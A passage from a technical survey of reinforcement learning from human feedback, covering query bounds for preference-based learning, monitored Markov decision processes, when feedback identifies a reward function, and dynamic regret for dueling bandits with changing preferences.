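In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy when it chose them actively, and about 200 when it didn't. With Δ = 0.05, it took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment to get within 0.01. The factor 1/Δ² alone is 400 in that case, so the theorem overstates how many questions this task required.

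### Postponing comparisons

The same separation works when people compare whole trajectories. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a trajectory's score is linear in its features and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The agent first learns a model of the environment without feedback. It then repeatedly picks the two policies whose average features differ most in the directions it has covered least, and runs each pair to produce two trajectories. People compare the trajectories only after this collection is finished. The agent then fits the score to their answers by maximum likelihood and plans with it. The same trajectories can be used to learn many rewards, as long as all are linear in the same features.

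The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs an answer for every pair of trajectories, including pairs collected mainly to learn about the environment. According to Zhan and colleagues, it needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs to find a policy within ε of the best. The new method needs the same number of pairs but only about κ²d²/ε² answers. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the new method needs about 100 million pairs and 260,000 answers. These figures leave out the episode length H, and the full bound on answers grows like H⁵, which is a factor of 100,000 for ten-step episodes.

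The factor 1/ε² remains here because scores can take any value, so there is always a smaller error to remove. The factor κ² grows exponentially with the range of trajectory scores. To reduce it, Zhan and colleagues analyse a version where people compare single actions. The bound then depends on how much one action can change the total reward when the agent otherwise acts optimally, which can be much less than the total reward of a trajectory.

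### How few questions can go with large losses

Zhan and colleagues select policies much as Pacchiano and colleagues do, except that the latter consider only policies that could still be the best. An agent that postpones all feedback can't rule any policy out, so it may keep running terrible ones until the exploration phase ends. A taxi learning this way would deliberately give very different rides, some very rough, before asking anyone which they preferred.

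Kong and Yang's agent likewise ignores rewards while it explores. In a finite environment, it needs about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode and an allowed error of 1 out of a possible 10, this is 110 million episodes, again with constants set to one. If D = 10 and Δ = 0.3, the agent asks only about 11,000 questions, but each exploratory episode can lose up to 10 units of reward. Reducing the allowed error to 0.1 raises the number of episodes to two billion but doesn't change the number of questions.

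| Result | Bound on reward lost while learning | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | κd√T, plus terms for the dynamics | One per round |
| Tucker and colleagues | c^(1/3)T^(2/3), including the price of questions | (T/c)^(2/3) |
| Kong and Yang | None beyond H per episode | HD²/Δ² |
| Zhan and colleagues | None beyond the largest possible loss per trajectory | κ²d²/ε², times a power of H |

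An agent that asks for less feedback loses more reward, even if it tries to earn reward from the start. With K = 1, the loss given by the second term of the Fixed-N bound is about 10,000 for an agent that sees only the first 10,000 of a million rewards, compared with about 1,000 for one that sees them all. Whether asking for less is better overall depends on the price of each question, so a query bound without a price isn't enough to decide.

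### Rewards the agent may never see

So far the agent could see any reward by paying for it. A monitored Markov decision process also covers cases where nobody is there to report the reward. It adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states and responds to the agent's actions. The monitor shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. For example, if a supervisor goes home, the agent still earns rewards for its actions but no longer sees them.

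*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a simple case where optimism fails. An agent in a corridor starts near a small coin and far from a large one. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are very valuable, so it goes to the nearer one. It collects the small reward without seeing it, so its estimate stays high and it keeps returning to the small coin. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press the button to discover this. Posterior sampling fails in the same way if the informative action is a bad choice in every environment the agent considers possible.

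The algorithm separates exploring from collecting reward. At each step t, it finds the state–action pair it has tried least often. If ln t divided by the number of times it has tried that pair exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise, it does what looks best. With a threshold of 1, it will have tried every pair about 14 times by step one million. Exploration never ends, but it takes up a shrinking share of the time.

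Parisi and colleagues prove that this agent converges to an optimal policy, but they don't bound how long it takes. They assume that every reward is visible under some circumstances and that the agent can get from any state–action pair to any other, which rules out traps.

If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to identify an optimal policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function the agent can't distinguish from the true one. A problem is unsolvable if no such policy exists, and hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of those functions, as when no reward is ever visible.

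In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) call a problem unsolvable if any reward is never visible. This is too strict by the definition above, because a hidden reward can't change which policy is best if it is the same for every action and occurs at a state that every policy visits equally often, such as the opening position in chess.

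For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be seen has its lowest possible value. In their example, one action leads to a snake and another to gold. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold because the third action could lead to a snake.

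An optimistic agent would pursue a hidden reward forever, because its uncertainty about that reward never shrinks. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore assign the lowest possible value to any reward the agent hasn't yet seen. But the agent may then avoid rewards that it could see with more effort, so for part of the time they run a second optimistic algorithm only to reveal hidden rewards.

They prove that their algorithm needs polynomially many samples to reach a nearly minimax-optimal policy, whether or not the problem is solvable. It also learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' algorithm on about four dozen benchmarks, and faster still when it was given a model of the monitor in advance.

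The benchmark in this guarantee can be much worse than the true optimum. If the gold is worth 0.5 and the hidden treasure 1, an agent that follows the minimax-optimal policy earns 0.5 less per round than the best action would, so its ordinary regret grows linearly. The agent also becomes cautious only after it has tried the hidden action often enough to conclude that it can't see the result. If that action leads to the snake, the agent is bitten on each of those tries without knowing it.

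## When can the reward never be recovered, however much the agent learns?

An agent may be unable to find the best policy if there is a reward it never observes. The same problem can arise even when people answer every question, because two different reward functions may lead them to give the same answers. In that case, neither more answers nor a better algorithm would help.

Two reward functions are equivalent for a kind of feedback if each possible answer has the same probability under both. This sorts all reward functions into groups, and even with unlimited feedback the agent can learn only which group contains the true one. The feedback identifies the reward if that group has a single member, and it identifies the best policy under the weaker condition that all members have the same optimal policies.

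### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so they can't detect a constant c added to the score of every trajectory. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with σ for the logistic curve, the probability of each answer becomes

$$\begin{aligned} P'(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) &= \sigma\big((s(\tau_1)+c) - (s(\tau_2)+c)\big) \\ &= \sigma\big(s(\tau_1) - s(\tau_2)\big) = P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2). \end{aligned}$$

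The constant is harmless, because the average score of every policy also rises by c and the best policy stays the best.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to any part of a reward function that doesn't affect these differences, such as how much a passenger dislikes a taxi used for every ride. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that learned scores are comparable only between options that the comparisons connect. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, we can add 5 to every poem's score without changing any answer, which matters only if the agent has to choose between a poem and a recipe.

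Comparisons of whole trajectories may also fail to show which part of a trajectory earned the reward. Suppose a courier robot can reach a customer by a canal path or a main road, each with two legs. The canal's legs have true rewards of 3 and 0, and the road's legs have 1 and 1. If we change the canal's rewards to 0 and 3, the totals are still 3 and 2, so people who compare whole trips prefer the canal 73% of the time under both reward functions. The canal is the better route under both, so this ambiguity is harmless too.

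The change from 3 and 0 to 0 and 3 is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later, and Φ can be any function of the state. In this example, γ is 1 and Φ is −3 halfway along the canal and 0 elsewhere. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except at its two ends, so the total reward for every trip between the same two points changes by the same amount. But if the robot could end its trip halfway, the canal would be better under the true reward, by 3 to 1, and the road would be better under the altered one, by 1 to 0.

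### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that unlimited feedback would provide if the reward function were R, and let g(R) be what we want to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

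$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Whether a learned reward is adequate depends on its use as well as the data, because any two reward functions that fit the data equally well must lead to the same result in that use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about welfare analysis. Learning from human feedback can produce useful policies, but this doesn't make the learned reward a measure of how well off people are.

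Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which ambiguities about the reward remain after learning from several kinds of data in a fixed environment. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, however, they prove only that certain ambiguities remain, not that there are no others.

| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
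| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the above, and the scale of the reward |
| The policy of a person who takes better actions more often | Shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| All optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

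The first row differs from the calculation above, where a constant stayed hidden, because Skalse and colleagues allow people to compare a single step with an empty trajectory, whose score is zero by definition. Such comparisons reveal the absolute level of each reward.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. If the noise follows a known logistic curve, the share of people who choose the worse option shows how much worse it is, whereas noiseless comparisons show only the order of the options. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the agent learned, but noiseless comparisons are not if that environment involves chance.

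*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to feedback with four possible answers. It first describes which rewards produce the same answers and then examines which guarantees still hold.

### Three cases where the best policy stays hidden

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when people compare segments of trajectories by the sum of the rewards in each, their comparisons can fail to identify the optimal policies in three cases.

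One such case is when people's answers contain no noise. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If a win gave 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both versions, people prefer a win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to a loss, so the agent can't learn whether to take the risk, however many of these comparisons it sees.

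If people's choices had logistic noise, the agent would eventually learn whether a win is worth 11 or 9. In 100,000 comparisons between a win and the safe outcome, people would choose the safe outcome about 2 times if a win is worth 11 and about 12 times if it is worth 9. So the agent would have to learn from very rare mistakes, and it would have to be right about why people make them.

Noiseless answers can also be insufficient in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −4 each, and people compare only single steps. They prefer the −4 steps, but they would still prefer them if the reward were −6 each and the two-step route were worse, so the agent can't learn from their answers which route is better.

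The second case concerns tasks that can end after different numbers of steps. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the agent gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. But people who compare segments of equal length give the same answers as before, with or without noise, because the change adds the same amount to both segments. Knox and colleagues found in experiments that the standard model performed catastrophically in such tasks without a special fix. Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the added constant if people judge by summed reward.

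In the third case, the discount factor γ is unknown and people compare only single steps, which gives no information about it. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 3 two steps later should wait if γ is 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 2.43. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.75, so the agent should take the immediate one. Not knowing γ doesn't matter when a language model gives one answer and the interaction ends, but it would matter if developers used a reward learned in this way to plan a whole conversation.

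### If people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues propose that people may judge a segment by how good its decisions are. They imagine one car speeding towards a wall that it hasn't yet hit and another that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first segment has the higher sum of rewards, since only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second.

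In their model, the score of a segment is minus its regret, which here means the expected loss from the segment's actions compared with optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^\star(s_t) - Q^\star(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

V⋆(s) is the expected future reward from state s if the agent acts optimally, and Q⋆(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally. This regret is for a single segment, unlike the agent's cumulative regret over T rounds.

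With this model, unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length identify the optimal policies, with or without noise. Segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so people rank the optimal segments highest. The actions in these segments are the optimal ones in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal.

But the comparisons may still not determine the reward. In the example with the risky action, noiseless judges of decisions give the same answers whether a win is worth 11 or 20, because the risk is worth taking in both cases. If the chance of winning later fell to 40%, the risky action's average reward would be −1.6 if a win is worth 11 and 2 if it is worth 20. If the true value is 11, an agent that had settled on 20 would then take a risk it should avoid.

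The model also requires people to recognise optimal actions and to prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome, such as winning the lottery with a ticket that was a bad buy. Knox and colleagues tested it on human preferences they collected for a simulated delivery task. It predicted the preferences better than the model based on summed reward, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

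### A small reward error can cause a large loss

Even when the feedback identifies the reward, the agent has only an estimate of it after a finite number of answers. The size of the error in this estimate is a poor predictor of how much reward the resulting policy loses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple example. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by minus that number gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives a function that is far from the original but ranks policies in the same order.

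A small average error on the training data can also mislead, as in the construction of Zhu and colleagues. Suppose an action that makes up 0.1% of the data has a true reward of 0 but an estimated reward of 1. All other estimates are exact, and the best other action has a reward of 0.9. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the estimate always picks the bad action and loses 0.9 each time. An average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on actions that make up a share p of the data. Testing on more data of the same kind would give the same small average error.

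Skalse and Abate therefore construct distances between reward functions that do track the loss. They first remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, such as shaping. Then they rescale both reward functions to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. For any distance d of this kind, there is a constant U with the following property. If policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learned reward R₂, then under the true reward R₁

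$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2),$$

where J₁(π) is the expected total reward of π under R₁. There is also a lower bound of the same form for the worst pair of policies, so a large distance means that optimising the learned reward can do serious damage. An agent can't calculate the distance to the true reward, however, because it doesn't know the true reward. The distance also depends on how the environment behaves, so the bound doesn't carry over to a new one.

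### Why an agent can do well without knowing the reward

An agent can make few mistakes without ever learning the reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person adds a hidden reward, such as one for courtesy to pedestrians, that is the same in every task. The agent proposes a policy, and if it falls short of the best by more than ε, the agent has made a mistake and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

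The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward functions and acts as if the one at its centre were true. After a mistake, it discards the half of the ellipsoid that the demonstration rules out and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, this reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))) each time. The algorithm never discards reward functions within ε/2 of the truth, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

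$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

which is of order d² log(d/ε), however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,100. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their upper bound assumes that people demonstrate complete policies. If they show single trajectories instead, it rises to about d²/ε², up to logarithms.

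The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers the reward. If the task is the same every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. The theorem also doesn't bound regret in the usual sense, because losses of up to ε don't count as mistakes.

An agent with low regret also leaves part of the reward unknown, because it rarely tries options that look bad. Suppose a courier robot has three routes, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 10,000 trips, a good algorithm uses the two worse routes only about 37 and 26 times. If the best route then closes, the robot has roughly a one in five chance of ranking the other two in the wrong order. Learning from optimal demonstrations can leave even more of the reward unknown. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards in states the demonstrator never visits can take almost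 any value, as long as they don't make going there look worthwhile.

A small change in the environment can also make a learned reward useless. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the person values success at 10 and failure at −10. The average is 0. Values of −1,000 for success and 1,000 for failure have the same average, so they explain the person's behaviour equally well. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the true average rises to 2, but the average under the wrong values falls to −200.

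Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, we can pick any expected reward for that action there and find a reward function that produces it and still fits all the old behaviour. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. It applies to learning from behaviour, which reveals only expected rewards, but not to learning from comparisons of trajectories, which would show that the person prefers success to failure. Comparisons still leave undetermined the rewards for transitions that were impossible before and become possible in the new environment.

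### What restores identifiability

Observing the person in more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. In the last example, suppose the person's choices reveal that the action is worth 0 on average when it succeeds 50% of the time and 2 when it succeeds 60% of the time. Success must then be worth 10 and failure −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source reveals something about the reward that the other does not. However, they note that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same.

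The agent can learn much faster if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues give the agent an environment where the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with zero reward. The agent adds a known reward for staying and observes whether the person stays. If the person leaves when the added reward is 0.3, the hidden reward is at most −0.3. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to find every hidden reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

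This recovers the reward up to a constant added to every state's reward. Amin and colleagues show that such a constant never changes the best policy in their tasks, because those tasks never end, unlike the ones in Knox and colleagues' second case. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state. If rewards can depend on the whole transition, shaping cannot be detected in any environment with the same discount factor.

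If the environment is fixed and the agent can choose only the task rewards, it can identify the unknown reward only if policies differ in every direction of the reward space. The agent cannot recover a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's value, whichever tasks it chooses.

Absolute ratings can provide information about the reward that comparisons can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model in which the reward of each answer varies around an average, with its own standard deviation. Comparisons can't identify the averages and standard deviations, since doubling all of them doesn't change how often one answer beats another. But knowing how often each answer's reward exceeds two fixed thresholds is enough to calculate them. For example, if the reward exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50% of cases, its average and standard deviation must both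 be 1.

Observing behaviour may not be enough to recover the reward, even if the agent has the right model of how people decide. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, which can mean giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) describe someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16) and finally enjoy the benefit (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. It isn't obvious which choice an agent should treat as what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount like this, observing behaviour generally can't identify the correct optimal policy.

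## What happens to the guarantees when preferences change over time?

The gym member's change of mind follows a rule that an agent could learn. But people's tastes also change with the season, their circumstances or fashion, in ways an agent can't foresee. Most of the theorems so far assume a fixed reward or preference matrix. The exceptions, such as the Borda regret bound of Saha, Koren and Mansour, let the matrix change but compare the agent with the best fixed option.

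Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, show with an example that an agent can have no regret against any fixed option and still choose badly when preferences change. Suppose option 1 always beats option 2 in the first half of T rounds, and the reverse holds in the second half. An agent that shows option 1 throughout has no regret against option 1, and none against option 2 because its losses in the second half cancel its gains in the first. But throughout the second half, every user would have preferred option 2.

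### Dynamic regret and two measures of change

Dynamic regret compares the agent with a benchmark that may change in every round. Let P_t be the preference matrix in round t, x_t and y_t the two options the agent shows, and b_t the benchmark, which is usually the current Condorcet winner. Then

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \frac{P_t(b_t, x_t) + P_t(b_t, y_t)}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \right].$$

The largest possible loss is 1/2 per round. In the example, the agent loses that much throughout the second half, so its dynamic regret is T/4, or 250,000 over a million rounds.

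No agent can keep dynamic regret sublinear if preferences change arbitrarily. If a coin toss before each round decided which of the two options wins, every choice would lose 1/4 per round on average. A useful bound therefore has to depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. S is the number of times the matrix changes, and V is the total variation, which adds up the largest change in any entry from each round to the next:

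$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{i,j} \left| P_t(i,j) - P_{t-1}(i,j) \right|.$$

In the example, S and V are both 1. If a probability instead drifted steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over 1,000 rounds, S would be about 1,000 but V would be only 0.2.

### How much change can an agent follow?

Saha and Gupta prove dynamic regret bounds that are, up to logarithmic factors, of order √(SKT) when preferences change S times and V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3) when their total variation is V. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these bounds in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

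The first rate is what an agent would achieve if it knew when the changes happened and started afresh each time. With S equal stretches of T/S rounds, its regret would be about √(KT/S) in each stretch and √(SKT) in total. For gradual drift, we can divide the rounds into blocks of length B and compare the agent with the best fixed option in each block. Learning afresh in every block adds about T√(K/B) to the regret. The fixed option may not stay the best as preferences drift within a block, which adds at most about BV over all blocks. Choosing B to balance these two terms gives the second rate.

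For K = 10 options, T = 1,000,000 rounds and S = 10 changes, the first bound is about 10,000 with constants set to one. For V = 10, the second bound is about 46,000, and the best block length is about 4,600 rounds. Ten abrupt changes can't produce a V above 10, so the first bound is better for them. The second bound is useful when preferences drift a little in every round, because S is then close to T.

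Since the agent can't lose more than 500,000 in a million rounds, the first bound becomes vacuous at S = 25,000, or one change every 40 rounds. The second becomes vacuous at V = 12,500, an average shift of 0.0125 per round. These figures leave out the theorems' factor of ln(KT/δ), which is about 20 here. With it, the first bound rises to about 200,000 for ten changes and is vacuous for more than about 60 changes. The second is already vacuous at V = 10.

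Saha and Gupta's algorithm runs two copies of Exp3 against each other, as in the derivation for von Neumann winners, but also adds a small share of the total weight to every option in each round. Exp3 alone gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated wins, so in the example with two halves, option 2 would need to win for about as long as it had lost before its weight caught up. The added share lets an option recover quickly when it starts winning.

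In the paper's simulations with ten options and ten stretches of fixed preferences, dynamic regret grew like √T, as the theorem predicts. But the algorithm did only slightly better than two others designed for a fixed benchmark. The preferences followed a random walk, which is much milder than the worst case in the lower bound.

### Detecting a change without knowing how many to expect

Setting the algorithm's learning rate requires knowing the number of changes, S, in advance. If S is unknown, the regret bound rises to S√(KT). Even ignoring the logarithmic factor, this is about 32,000 for ten changes and becomes vacuous at about 160 changes.

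Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm needs no such information. It assumes a Condorcet winner in every round and divides time into episodes, each ending when the agent detects a change. Each episode starts with all options in a "good" set. In each round, the agent draws two options at random from this set and updates an estimate of the margin between them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops an option from the set once some rival has beaten it by a total margin of K√n over any stretch of n rounds. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, that is an average margin of 0.1 per round.

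An option the agent has dropped may later become the winner, and the agent wouldn't notice because it no longer compares that option with anything. So at random times, it puts all the options back in play for a while. These replays last 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. A replay of length m begins with probability 1/√(ms), where s is the number of rounds since the episode started. If an option in the good set does badly during a replay, the agent removes it from the set. When the set is empty, the agent discards what it has learned and starts a new episode.

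The replay probabilities balance the regret from replays against the regret from undetected changes. Suppose a change makes the agent lose Δ per round. Detecting it takes a replay of about K²/Δ² rounds, and the agent waits about K√s/Δ rounds for one to begin. It therefore loses about K√s while waiting, whatever the size of Δ. Larger changes lose more per round, but shorter replays can detect them, and shorter replays begin more often. In an episode of n rounds, about 2√(n/m) replays of length m begin, each adding about K√m to the regret, so the replays of each length add about 2K√n in total.

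False alarms are rare. As long as an option remains the Condorcet winner, nothing beats it on average, so with high probability the agent doesn't drop it in replays that begin during that time. A restart therefore means that the winner has changed. Adding up the losses gives dynamic regret of at most

$$c\,K \log^3(T)\sqrt{(S_w + 1)T},$$

where S_w is the number of times the winner changes and c is a constant. S_w can be much smaller than S. If one option always beats two others 55% of the time, and those two take turns beating each other, the matrix changes in every round but the winner never does.

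Saha and Gupta's theorem holds for any benchmark that switches S times, so it already covers changes of winner, although Kleine Buening and Saha present counting these changes as an improvement on earlier work. Their advance is a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of changes even when that number is unknown. However, the bound depends more heavily on K and has a large logarithmic factor. With ten options, ten changes of winner and c = 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss until T passes two trillion.

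### Which changes can an agent ignore?

Some changes in which option is best hardly matter. If the lead passes back and forth between two nearly equal options, an agent can stay with either of them. Suk and Agarwal (2023) ask in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* when an agent can ignore such changes without being told which ones they are.

An option counts as unsafe if, over some stretch of n rounds, its total shortfall from each round's best option is at least √(Kn), where K is the number of options. With ten options and a stretch of 1,000 rounds, that is an average shortfall of 0.1 per round. A significant shift happens once every option has been unsafe at some point since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option would have been a reasonable choice throughout.

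The goal is dynamic regret of order √(KLT) for an agent that doesn't know L, the number of significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal prove that this is possible, up to logarithmic factors, if the options can be ranked in every round so that two conditions hold. For any three options ranked A, B, C from best to worst, A's margin over C must be at least as large as A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and no larger than the sum of those two margins. These conditions are much like those Yue and colleagues assumed for fixed preferences, but here the ranking may change in every round.

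If the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner, the goal is impossible. The proof uses three options and two matrices, with ε much smaller than 1/√T.

| Chance that the first option beats the second | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 − ε |
| 2 against 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 − ε |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 0 |

A coin toss picks matrix A or B in each round. Option 1 wins under A and option 3 wins under B, but option 2 is always within ε of the winner, so it is safe and there are no significant shifts. Options 1 and 3 each lose by 1/2 in half the rounds, or 1/4 per round on average.

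The agent doesn't see the coin toss. Averaged over the toss, every duel is 50–50, so the answers contain no information about which option is safe. Always showing option 2 would work here but would fail in a second environment where options 1 and 2 swap roles. The answers look the same in both environments, and every option is unsafe in at least one of them, so any agent's regret in one of the two is at least T/8, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

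These matrices break the second condition, because the margin of 1/2 between options 1 and 3 far exceeds the two margins of ε that separate them from option 2. Suk and Agarwal give another construction that breaks only the first, so neither condition is enough alone. The result doesn't contradict the bounds in S or S_w, because S and S_w are both about T/2 here, which makes those bounds vacuous.

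### Changing Borda winners

Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, show that an agent minimizing Borda regret can track only the significant shifts, with no conditions on the preferences. Its dynamic regret is of order L^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L now counts significant shifts in Borda score. This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and the agent doesn't need to know L. For K = L = 10 and a million rounds, it gives about 46,000. Saha and Gupta's earlier Borda bound gives about 136,000 for ten changes and requires the agent to know the number of changes.

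Using Borda scores avoids the impossibility result because its hard case then counts as severe change. Option 2 has a Borda score of about 0.5 in every round, while the current winner has about 0.75, so option 2 no longer counts as safe. The many resulting shifts make the bound vacuous.

The 2024 paper also extends the method to Condorcet winners by scoring each option with a weighted average of its win rates against opponents. Equal weights give the Borda score. Putting all the weight on the current winner gives a score for Condorcet regret, but the agent has to learn which weights to use. The result requires that each round have one option that beats every opponent at least as often as any other option would. The remaining options need no ranking and may beat each other in cycles.

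In the table, S is the number of changes, and the kind of change counted depends on the result. The values assume K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and S = 10 (or V = 10), and omit constants and logarithms.

| Result | What it counts | Condition on preferences | Must know the amount of change? | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | Changes of winner | Condorcet winner | Yes | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
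| Saha and Gupta | Total variation | Condorcet winner | Yes | (VK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 46,000 |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | Changes of winner | Condorcet winner | No | K√(ST) | 32,000 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | Significant shifts | Ranking with both conditions | No | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | Significant Borda shifts | None | No | (SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 46,000 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | Changes of approximate winner | One option does best against every opponent | No | S^(1/3)K^(2/3)T^(2/3) | 100,000 |

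The last bound can still be the most useful one for Condorcet regret if the winner changes constantly but only slightly, because an approximate winner may then last a long time.

### Correcting an agent after it acts

An explicit correction gives an agent more information than a comparison does. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) studies agents that keep notes on each user's preferences. The agent asks before acting if its notes don't settle what the user wants, and the user can correct it afterwards. But outdated notes can still seem clear. If an agent has noted that a user's favourite drink is Coke, it keeps bringing Coke without asking after the user has switched to Sprite.

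The proposition covers agents that see no ambiguity in any round, with preferences that change at most S times. A policy that never uses feedback received after acting makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, while one that updates after the first error following each change makes at most S mistakes.

Suppose one action is right until a round chosen uniformly at random from T rounds, and another is right from then on. Without corrections, the agent sees the same things no matter when the change happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing. In round t, the second action is right with probability t/T, so the agent errs with probability at least the smaller of t/T and 1 − t/T. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at least about 250,000 expected mistakes, while an agent that learns from corrections makes one.

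The second part assumes that the user truthfully corrects every error, that each correction identifies the right action, and that one update is enough until the next change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. The first part also depends on the agent asking only when its notes seem unclear. If it instead checked the user's preference every 1,000 rounds and got truthful answers, it would ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds and make at most about 1,000 mistakes per change.

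The experiments tested the agents on household tasks with 40 users simulated by a language model. After the users' preferences changed, an agent that only asked questions before acting succeeded in 35.7% of test tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. An agent that only learned from corrections succeeded in 68.3%, and one that also asked questions succeeded in 68.8%. The two agents that used corrections still failed almost a third of the tasks, although they had practised repeatedly with the new preferences. The proposition assumes that a correction in one situation fixes an agent's behaviour in all the others, which evidently did not happen here.

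### Few results for whole trajectories

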